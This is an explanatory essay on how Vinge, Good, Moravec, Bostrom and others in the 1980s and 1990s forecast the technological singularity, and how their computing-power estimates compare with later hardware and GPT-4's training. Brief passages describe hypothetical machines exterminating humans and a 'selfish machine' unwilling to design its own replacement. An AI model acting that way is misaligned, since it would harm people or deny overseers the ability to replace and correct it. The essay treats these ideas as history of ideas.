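# What people in the 1980s and 1990s expected of the technological singularity, and what has happened since

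## What the singularity meant in the 1980s and 1990s

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines or minds more intelligent than humans take over technical progress. Some writers add that nobody can foresee what comes after it. The idea goes back to remarks by mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s, but Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, gave it its name and most of its present form. Other important figures were the roboticist Hans Moravec, who tried to estimate when computers would match the brain, and the engineer Eric Drexler, who wrote about molecular machinery. In the late 1990s a younger circle of philosophers, economists and programmers joined the discussion, mostly on an e-mail list. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and most of that period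 has now passed.

### The history of the term

The earliest use of the word that Vinge found comes from John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes a passage from a tribute that von Neumann's friend Stanislaw Ulam published in a mathematical journal in May 1958, after von Neumann's death. In the passage, which does not concern thinking machines, Ulam recalls a conversation between the two men about the ever faster progress of technology. It seemed to them that the world was approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their known form. Both men would have known "essential singularity" as a technical term for a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it has no limit there, finite or infinite.

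I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, brought machines into the idea of the singularity. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to be far ahead of the best human in every field, so one that beats everyone only at chess and chemistry does not qualify. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion" and would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought somebody would more likely than not build one before the end of the twentieth century.

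Vinge came to the subject through fiction. The journalist Kevin Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, credits his 1981 novella *True Names* with depicting a visual cyberspace three years before William Gibson's *Neuromancer*. Many early internet users told writers of Kelly's generation that the novella had shaped their thinking about privacy and anonymity. In 1982, Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel. He then wrote a column of about 900 words on the idea for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. His own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry has no earlier citation.

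In the column, Vinge flatly predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As a novelist, he complained that if the prediction was right, nobody could write a realistic story about an interstellar future, because the people in it would be beyond the author's understanding. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead would need a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

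Ten years later NASA asked Vinge for a talk, and he presented the full version of the argument at a symposium in Ohio in March 1993. In the abstract he predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He looked for precursors while preparing the talk, and seems to have found von Neumann's remark only then. It was therefore partly Vinge himself who, in retrospect, traced the idea from von Neumann through Good to his own work. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that von Neumann had been talking about technological progress so advanced that the situation would become unknowable, whereas he thought the fundamental reason for the singularity was that technology creates something smarter than human.

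Other writers used the word differently. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler in the magazine *Analog*, a character explains Singularity as the time when technology changes so fast that trying to keep up overwhelms people, which is much closer to von Neumann's sense. By 1994 the word was common enough for a science fiction magazine to make fun of people who talked excitedly about it and found ordinary work on microelectronics pointless. The astronomical metaphor also led readers to think that something becomes infinite, which Vinge denied more than once. In his September 2005 talk for Accelerating Change, he explained that he had meant a place where some regularity is lost, as in mathematics, and where nothing need become infinite.

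### Four routes to superintelligence

Vinge described four routes to superintelligence (an intellect well above the human level). Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The interfaces between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. Vinge saw the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, but the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so a halt in hardware progress would have hurt all three.

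He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, and thought they were very likely much easier than building a machine mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He said that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of a human and a computer. He thought a direct link into the brain carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second if surgeons could place the electrodes precisely enough. Because they could not, he considered letting the connection grow as the brain formed, and proposed experiments on animal embryos.

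Vinge thought the internet was progressing faster than anything else on his list, and he wrote that it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". Most of its users were then at universities, and his best example of its power was the help that system administrators gave one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building minds from scratch, since humans would take part in the change, but he ended up unsure. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that a mind with a long evolutionary history of deadly competition might be more dangerous than an artificial one.

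### Weak and strong superhumanity

The same paper distinguishes weak superhumanity, a mind like a human one that runs faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different and higher kind. This distinction matters for almost every prediction in the field.

Vinge's example of the weak form is a mind that thinks a million times faster than its human keepers. It would experience a year in about 32 seconds, and more than 50,000 years in three weeks of outside time. This is presumably why Vinge guessed that a weakly superhuman entity would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time. For the strong form he had only an analogy. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life, and he thought it would not unless it were first rewired.

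Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like. His best guess was a mind with very high-bandwidth links to other minds, able to copy and merge pieces of itself and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. Words like "self" and "death" would then lose their usual meanings. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, while the best guesses about the world after the singularity would have to start from the strong kind. This makes his forecast hard to check, because he offered no test for recognising a strongly superhuman mind. The weak kind is easier to test for, since one can measure whether a machine does a human's work faster than a human.

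### The state of AI at the time

Vinge's forecast owed little to the success of AI research. In the early 1980s companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. These worked within narrow limits, failed on cases the rules did not cover, and were expensive to update. In the late 1980s the market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed, funders cut back, and people in the field came to call this an "AI winter". Research on neural networks, the basis of today's systems, had revived in the mid-1980s, but the networks were still small. The most visible progress was in chess. By 1993, as Vinge noted, programs could beat almost all humans, though the world champion, Garry Kasparov, did not lose a match to one until 1997.

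Scepticism was the respectable position, and Vinge expected it to keep getting favourable coverage for some time. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. John Searle and Roger Penrose had also raised philosophical objections. Searle argued that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them, and Penrose that no algorithm can fully reproduce human mathematical insight. Vinge responded to these objections by citing a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", which the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. As its title suggests, the participants generally agreed that a mind could exist on something other than a biological brain. They disagreed about how much computing a brain does, but the majority accepted Moravec's view that computers would match that amount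 in ten to forty years.

Vinge remained confident because hardware was steadily improving, but he also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Perhaps Searle or Penrose was right, or single neurons did far more computing than people believed. In that case, hardware improvement would begin to slow in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. There would be very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably experience this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

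### Three claims under one word

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* to have the idea examined properly. He complained that conversations about it wandered too widely to do this. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and thirteen did. Good, Moravec and Drexler were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians list, an e-mail forum for people who hoped to transcend human limits through technology.

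The most useful comment came from Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints it with several of the others. Bostrom observed that people used "the singularity" for at least three things, which he called Verticality (technical progress becomes so fast that its curve is nearly vertical), Superintelligence (somebody creates minds well above the human level) and Unpredictability (nobody before the event can know what comes after it). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but it was unclear whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and the third did not, it was unclear whether there had been no singularity or whether there had been one and Vinge was wrong about its nature.

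Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, and it is, but the answer can determine whether a forecast came true. Suppose that in 2030 a machine outdoes every human at every intellectual task while the world economy keeps growing at three per cent a year. A forecaster who predicted "singularity by 2030" would be right if they meant Superintelligence and wrong if they meant Verticality. One could test Unpredictability only indirectly, by waiting to see how badly people's earlier expectations of the period turned out. Some forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s make clear which claim they are about. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued for expecting superhuman artificial intelligence within the first third of the twenty-first century, and an observer in 2034 can check that without deciding what a singularity is.

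The second claim also needs a threshold. Good's definition sets a very high one, while Vinge's network route sets a low one or none. On the Extropians list, Damien Sullivan used the lack of a high threshold to argue that the singularity had already happened. He wrote that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, so firms and markets are already intelligences that make things too complex for any one human mind.

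When pressed, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of further technical progress, and that progress after it would be harder to understand than past progress. He now treated near-vertical progress as a plausible side effect. Hanson thought this left out the part that needed defending. He argued that most people would grant that minds far above ours might arise over a billion years, but Vinge had made the radical claim that this would take a few years, and had supported it mainly with an analogy to the rise of humankind.

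Unpredictability drew the most objections. Bostrom thought it a mistake to include it in the definition, because anyone who believes that nothing after the singularity is knowable has no reason to try to make it go well. He expected a good deal to be knowable, for example that a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. Vinge kept his intuition but conceded that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view more plausible. Bostrom later dropped the word, and at the start of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people group under "the singularity" and writes about superintelligence instead. Philosophers still use the term. David Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, takes it to mean a fundamental discontinuity in history beyond which humanity's fate depends largely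 on how people interact with artificial agents, a definition that doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict what follows.

### Three expected outcomes

Predictions from the period about what would happen to people after the singularity fall roughly into three groups. They are grouped here only for clarity, and several writers thought more than one outcome possible.

In the golden-age scenario, superintelligence brings humans abundance, very long life or a share in its powers. In Vinge's best case, humans would become their own successors. Immortality would be possible, and anyone who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly and might even seem to be in charge. Vinge found this outcome unsettling too, because a mind that never grows would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that does grow might eventually feel little kinship with the person it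 started as.

In the extermination scenario, machines destroy or displace humans as competitors or obstacles. Vinge named physical extinction as one possibility in the same paper, but he was not sure it was the most frightening one, and he asked his audience to think of the different ways humans treat animals. Drexler had raised a related worry that governments with sufficiently capable nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

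In the withdrawal scenario, the machines develop so fast that they lose interest in human affairs and leave. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenage contributor to the Extropians list, gave "moderate probability" to a version he called leakage (quoted in Bostrom 1998, *Re: List of Zone Barriers*). In this version, the universe is a poor home for superintelligences and easy to leave, so they go at once and humanity keeps an untouched world. In Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, humans disappear instead, and a few survivors who sat out the event in stasis find the Earth empty. Finney (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, concluded from the account of the character who lived closest to the event that the cause was not advanced AI but a technology close to telepathy, which had joined people into a group mind.

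## Dating the event from the falling cost of computing

Most people who put a year on the singularity worked it out from the price of computers. They needed three numbers: the operations per second needed to match a human brain (B), the operations per second that a machine of some fixed price can do today (C), and the time this power takes to double (D). Hardware parity, the date at which the machine matches the brain, is then D × log2(B/C) years away. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the brain estimate, a large error in it moves the date relatively little. If the estimate is ten times too low and computers double in power every 18 months, the formula predicts parity five years too early. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the whole interval in proportion.

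Vinge based his range of 2005 to 2030 largely on this trend, for which he cited Moravec. He thought writing the software would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become "substantially more powerful than humans' natural equipment", though he did not say by how much.

### How Moravec measured the brain

Moravec came to the question in the early 1970s, while trying to make a computer at Stanford see in three dimensions. The laboratory's PDP-10 ran roughly a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), far too slow for even basic vision in real time. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed existing computers were fast enough and only theory was missing, and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

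Moravec set out his case in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). A reply filed under McCarthy's initials, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), disputes it, arguing that the ideas of the time might fail even with a billion times the computing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. It adds that existing computers might do the job if somebody programmed them well enough.

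A later version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), estimates the gap in two ways. Moravec credited the human visual system with 10,000 simple operations per second, each covering an image of a million points. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower. He reduced this factor to about 100,000 because a program need not process every part of every picture. He also estimated the capacity of the whole nervous system at 4×10^13 bits per second, based on 40 billion neurons that could each switch on or off a thousand times a second. He called this about a million times the power of the PDP-10, though his own figures give a ratio of nearly five million.

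For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec used a more careful method, and most later forecasts trace back to it. He compared the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, with robot vision programs that do some of the same work. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the full arithmetic. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

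In 1988 Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by the number of neurons and got 10^13 operations per second. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, since neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times that of the retina, which gives 10^14 operations per second. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), a preview of his next book, *Robot*, gives the same figure.

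A computer performing 10^14 operations per second could run only a thousand instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand neurons does without simulating each one.

Moravec had one independent check on his figure for the brain's computing power, which came from chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match it, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two figures consistent. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded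 about as plausible.

*Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998) collects objections and Moravec's replies. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher in computational neuroscience, doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. For his own estimate, he assumed about 100 million columns of cortical cells, each linked to one per cent of the others, with 100 signals per second on each link. The result was 10^16 events per second, a hundred times Moravec's number.

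Moravec gave an evolutionary argument for scaling by volume rather than by number of neurons. Two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximise computation per unit of volume. He was less sure that the retina was typical of the brain. It has to be thin and transparent, which might have made its computation unusually dense and the estimate of 10^14 too high, or might have limited its computation and made the estimate too low.

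### How the date moved

| When Moravec made the estimate | Brain, operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 (as he recalled it in 2004) | 10^12 | A project on the scale of Apollo, costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1978 | A million PDP-10s | A $1 million computer | About 1988 |
| End of the 1970s (as recalled in 2004) | Not restated | A supercomputer, given the effort that went into weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
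| 1988 | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer; a $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010; by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | In the 2020s |

The expected date moved later for about fifteen years and then settled near 2030. In the 1970s Moravec imagined that a government would pay for a crash programme. By the mid-1980s he had given up on this and was waiting until the hardware was cheap enough for ordinary use, which accounts for much of the early delay.

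But Moravec had also been wrong about prices. In 1978 he thought $1,000 would buy a machine somewhat weaker than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost a billion dollars. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, which would have cut the total to a million dollars by 1988. According to his 1998 paper, however, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in a cheap personal computer in 1990. The two prices are not strictly comparable, since the 1978 machine was little more than a processor with memory, but prices had not fallen anywhere near a thousandfold. Later discussion tends to start with *Mind Children* and mostly omits this forecast, which makes his record look better than it was.

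In 1998 Hans Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain tenfold, but his predicted date for reaching it hardly changed. New price data from the 1990s showed that the computing power available for a given price was doubling every 12 months, instead of every two years as it once had, and this faster growth offset the higher estimate.

### Hardware or intelligence

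In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Readers still disagree about whether he was forecasting human-level AI by 2010 or only the hardware for it.

The claim that Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 is hard to defend. In 1998 he explained that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one human "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", and that AI would have to wait until a suitable computer cost about $1,000. But he did date machine intelligence as well as hardware, and he put it within about a decade of his date for cheap hardware. Kirkus Reviews quotes the opening sentence of *Mind Children*, which predicts that robots with human intelligence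 will be "common within fifty years", or by 2038. According to the Social Science Research Council's entry on the book, he expected human equivalence in machines within forty years, or by 2028.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) again treated hardware and software separately. It predicted that hardware would match the brain in less than fifty years, and that the software would come from robotics, which would add abilities to machines in roughly the order in which animals had evolved them.

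In practice he assumed that progress in AI would follow progress in hardware. His main evidence was what he called the big freeze, the period from 1960 to 1990 when the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS. General computing power grew 100,000-fold in those years, but budgets shrank as fast as computers improved. After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, and robots went from being unable to cross a room reliably to driving across the country.

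Hanson was not convinced. He granted that progress in chess, speech and image recognition had kept pace with hardware, but said many AI researchers had avoided those subjects because computing speed limited progress there. They thought progress in the fields they chose instead depended on how much knowledge a program contained. He also asked why, if only speed mattered, one should not dismiss nearly all the researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

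Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers have 100-MIPS workstations, the cost of computing halves every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS. They succeed in year 20, when ordinary workstations reach that speed. If their funders keep only ten researchers and buy supercomputers for them, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model still left out how trial and error depends on the number of researchers. Unless crowding made researchers less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people when the hardware became cheap.

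In this model, the software is ready as soon as the hardware is. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers enormous machines overnight, but he thought computing power was the limit under normal conditions. In the same exchange, he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020". It therefore seems fair to judge him on both dates.

### Other forecasts from the same curve

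Bostrom used Moravec's number, 10^14 operations per second, as the lower end of a range. For the upper end, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and about 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5×10^12. Its speed would have to double about six times to reach 10^14 and about sixteen times to reach 10^17, so he expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

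Both forecasts came true. In a 2005 postscript Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6×10^14 operations per second, and the fastest supercomputers passed 10^17 between 2016 and 2018. Bostrom had thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, would be of little use for predictions beyond about 2012, and that forecasters would then have to look directly at what was physically possible.

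His guess about software was much less accurate. He expected neuroscience to supply the brain's learning rules and basic structure by about 2012, and wrote that backpropagation, the standard method for training artificial neural networks, "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now train the largest systems with backpropagation, and have drawn comparatively little on discoveries about the brain made since 1997.

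In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technology speeds up because people use the products of each stage to build the next. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it, as relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He concluded that growth was faster than exponential. By his count, computing power per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years until the mid-1960s, and every year by 2001. He estimated that the brain performs 2×10^16 operations per second (10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections each, 200 operations per second per connection), and in the essay he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2023.

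Alexander Chislenko, one of the commentators in Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, had already objected to this kind of reasoning. He thought that extending a trend without analysing its causes was a mental exercise, like one he had done with his son, when they worked out how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He noted that forecasters had been excited about population growth, then energy use, then space travel, and that each had slowed down, and he suspected that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak.

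At the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, two minorities disagreed with Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One held that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The other thought single neurons might compute so much that hardware was as much as ten orders of magnitude short. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, or fifty years at 18 months each, which would have delayed parity only to the early 2040s. A singularity was therefore still possible even on the most pessimistic guess about neurons, as long as computing power kept doubling at that rate. This is presumably why Vinge, when he imagined how he might be wrong, had the growth in computing power level off.

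### Did the curve level off?

Vinge's sign of failure was a slowdown in the early 2000s caused by the complexity of chip design. Around 2004, the clock speed of ordinary processors, which had risen for decades, stalled at 3 to 4 gigahertz, and manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip instead.

The cause was mostly heat. As transistors shrank further, they leaked current, and their power consumption no longer fell in step with their size. Engineers had warned about heat and leakage in 1996. Moravec knew of the warnings but discounted them, because engineers had published similar ones in the mid-1970s and progress had then sped up. He expected components based on quantum interference to replace ordinary transistors as the transistors reached their limits, but that hasn't happened.

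Design complexity did not hold the industry back. A large graphics chip now has more than 90 billion transistors, which engineers rely on design software to lay out. The price of computing also kept falling, though more slowly. In a 2022 study for the research institute Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu found that the computing power a dollar buys in graphics processors had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. Vinge never said how much progress had to slow to count as his sign, and someone who looked only at clock speeds in 2005 could reasonably have concluded that it had appeared.

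How accurate the dated forecasts were depends on what counts as a computer. If a graphics card counts, the 1988 forecast of 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 by 2030 came true thirteen years early. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, which went on sale in 2017 for $699, does about 1.1×10^13. Nvidia's RTX 5090 does about 10^14 and had a list price of $1,999 in January 2025, close to $1,000 in 1998 money, although shops have often charged more. So Moravec's forecast for the 2020s also roughly came true, about seven years later than yearly doubling would have brought it.

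These are peak speeds for parallel arithmetic, and the card also needs a computer to run in. Moravec counted instructions on general-purpose machines. A good desktop processor, with 16 cores at 5 gigahertz and perhaps four instructions per cycle, executes about 3×10^11 instructions per second, still only about 1/300 of his figure.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested in the 1998 commentary that the computing power might come from cheap specialised chips. Moravec agreed that these sometimes helped, citing graphics hardware, but thought their advantage might not last, since ordinary processors had just made special modem chips unnecessary. The advantage of specialised chips has lasted more than twenty-five years, and without it Moravec's forecast would have failed.

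Kurzweil's date proved wrong. In 2023 the best consumer graphics card cost about $1,600 and did 8×10^13 operations per second, about 1/400 of what he had forecast per dollar. Even counting the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs mostly use, the shortfall was more than tenfold. His estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's, and he assumed that the time computing power per dollar took to double would keep shrinking, but it grew.

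Nobody has settled how much the brain computes. The most thorough attempt is probably Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith compared several methods, including extrapolation from the retina. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to do what the brain does, with the right software, and unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed. At 10^15, matching the brain's computing power today would take about ten graphics cards, or $20,000 at list price. The upper figure is close to what the most pessimistic people at the 1992 workshop had in mind, so the range of serious opinion was still very wide almost thirty years later.

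### Running a mind and producing one

By the middle estimates, the hardware arrived roughly on time. Supercomputers passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005, and in the same postscript Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Programs that could hold a conversation on almost any subject appeared about seventeen years later. The delay was largely because producing a program can take far more computing than running it.

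Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. A machine doing 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's estimate for the human brain, would need about 6,300 years to do this. Finishing in three months would require about 2.5×10^18 operations per second, or 25,000 times Moravec's estimate.

The forecasters had a reason to expect that training would take less computing. Bostrom imagined that a machine with as much computing power as a brain could learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects. Twenty years of learning at 10^14 operations per second come to about 6×10^22 operations, roughly 1/300 of what it took to train GPT-4. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and nobody knew how to give a machine the same start. Current training methods also need far more examples than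 a child does.

An unsigned wiki entry, *Hans Moravec*, summarises a later argument about this mistake. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, estimated that the finished program would need about 10^16 operations per second, not enormously more than Moravec's 10^13, but that training it would take around 10^33 operations in total. On her view, Moravec's error would be leaving out the training. Yudkowsky agreed that this was an error, but thought the more basic one was assuming, without good reason, that an artificial mind needs the same processing power as a brain.

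Moravec did consider training in the 1998 paper, where he noted that a learned program can be copied, so that each customer's machine is "born" educated. He expected manufacturers to train robot minds on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computers inside the robots. He was right that training would need a much more powerful computer, but his factor was too small, since a supercomputer of that size would still need more than six years to train GPT-4. He also left training out of his date, which depended only on when the computer inside the robot became affordable.

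His economics suffered from the same omission. If each artificial mind needs its own computer, nobody will build one until the computer costs less than a person, which is how he arrived at $1,000. If one training run yields a program that millions of people can use, a very expensive run can be worthwhile. David Villa, another of the 1998 commentators, thought it would be worth spending $20 million just to prove that machine intelligence was possible. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that nobody outside "a small circle of irrelevant goofballs" expected enough from AI to pay that much. He was about right on the cost. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

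After that, spending mattered more than the falling cost of computing. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it grows only about 1.3-fold a year, so most of the growth must have come from buying more chips and running them for longer, which none of the forecasters of the 1990s had projected.

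The remaining objection is that speed is useless without the right software. Chislenko supposed that researchers could already model the intelligence of a small insect. If computers then became a million times faster with a million times more memory, he wrote, the result would be "a lot of very fast insects". He thought real progress would need better methods of design, which slow humans would have to invent or programs would have to evolve. Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher who commented on Moravec's paper, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform. Not much came of it. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a human's, while he estimated that AI's computers fell short by a factor of a hundred million.

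Chislenko was right about programs whose abilities are fixed in advance. An expert system from 1985 would run enormously faster on a modern graphics card but would contain no more knowledge. He was wrong about programs that learn, because a larger network trained on more data can acquire abilities that a smaller one lacks, often with few changes to the method. But researchers still had to invent those methods. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind GPT-4, in 2017, twelve years after supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate.

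## Machines that design better machines

With the right software, a computer as powerful as a brain would match a person. Most of the forecasters expected a self-improvement loop to lead from there to superintelligence, with AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. Vinge called the resulting runaway the essence of the singularity. Few people at the time tried to estimate how fast the loop would run. Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky did, and Robin Hanson disputed the assumption on which both their estimates depend.

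### Good's argument

Good had the idea six years before his famous 1965 paper. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur.

Good (1962) gave the steps three years later in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but that creatures had human form for only the last million or so. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who built one could probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. The builders would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical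 one. From then on science would develop explosively, by which Good meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science".

AI did not develop in this order. Programs could write passable essays while robots were still clumsier than lizards. But the last step doesn't depend on the earlier ones. A machine that can do research on machines can design better ones, which can then do the same, no matter how the first was developed.

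Good saw several ways the loop might fail. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead. A brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, like a business that has grown too large. Or machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Machines would then be superb at retrieving information and could translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would look uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. An editor of the book added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them, which is close to the objection Hanson made in the 1990s.

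*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives a shorter and better-known version of the argument. It relies only on the point that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. Those machines would also be ultraintelligent, so the same reasoning applies to them, and Good expected such machines to design all later ones.

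Good's argument makes it plausible that machines would keep improving past the human level, but not that they would go far beyond it. If each machine improved on the last by only half as much as the one before, the total improvement would approach a limit. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument and named the premise it lacks. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes this premise as the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's argument also doesn't establish whether each new generation would take a day or a century to design.

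### Solomonoff's equation

Solomonoff (1985), a physicist by training who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, proposed a timetable in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. He imagined that about ten years after the first machine with human-level ability in science and mathematics, people would have built ten thousand copies, which together would roughly equal the whole community of computer scientists.

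He then described what would follow with two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, humans and machines together, with the original community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows by however much computing power the money buys. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halved the cost every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. The two equations combine into one:

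dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

A population whose growth rate is proportional to its size grows exponentially and is finite at every date. If the growth rate is proportional to the square of its size, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and the population becomes infinite at a definite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

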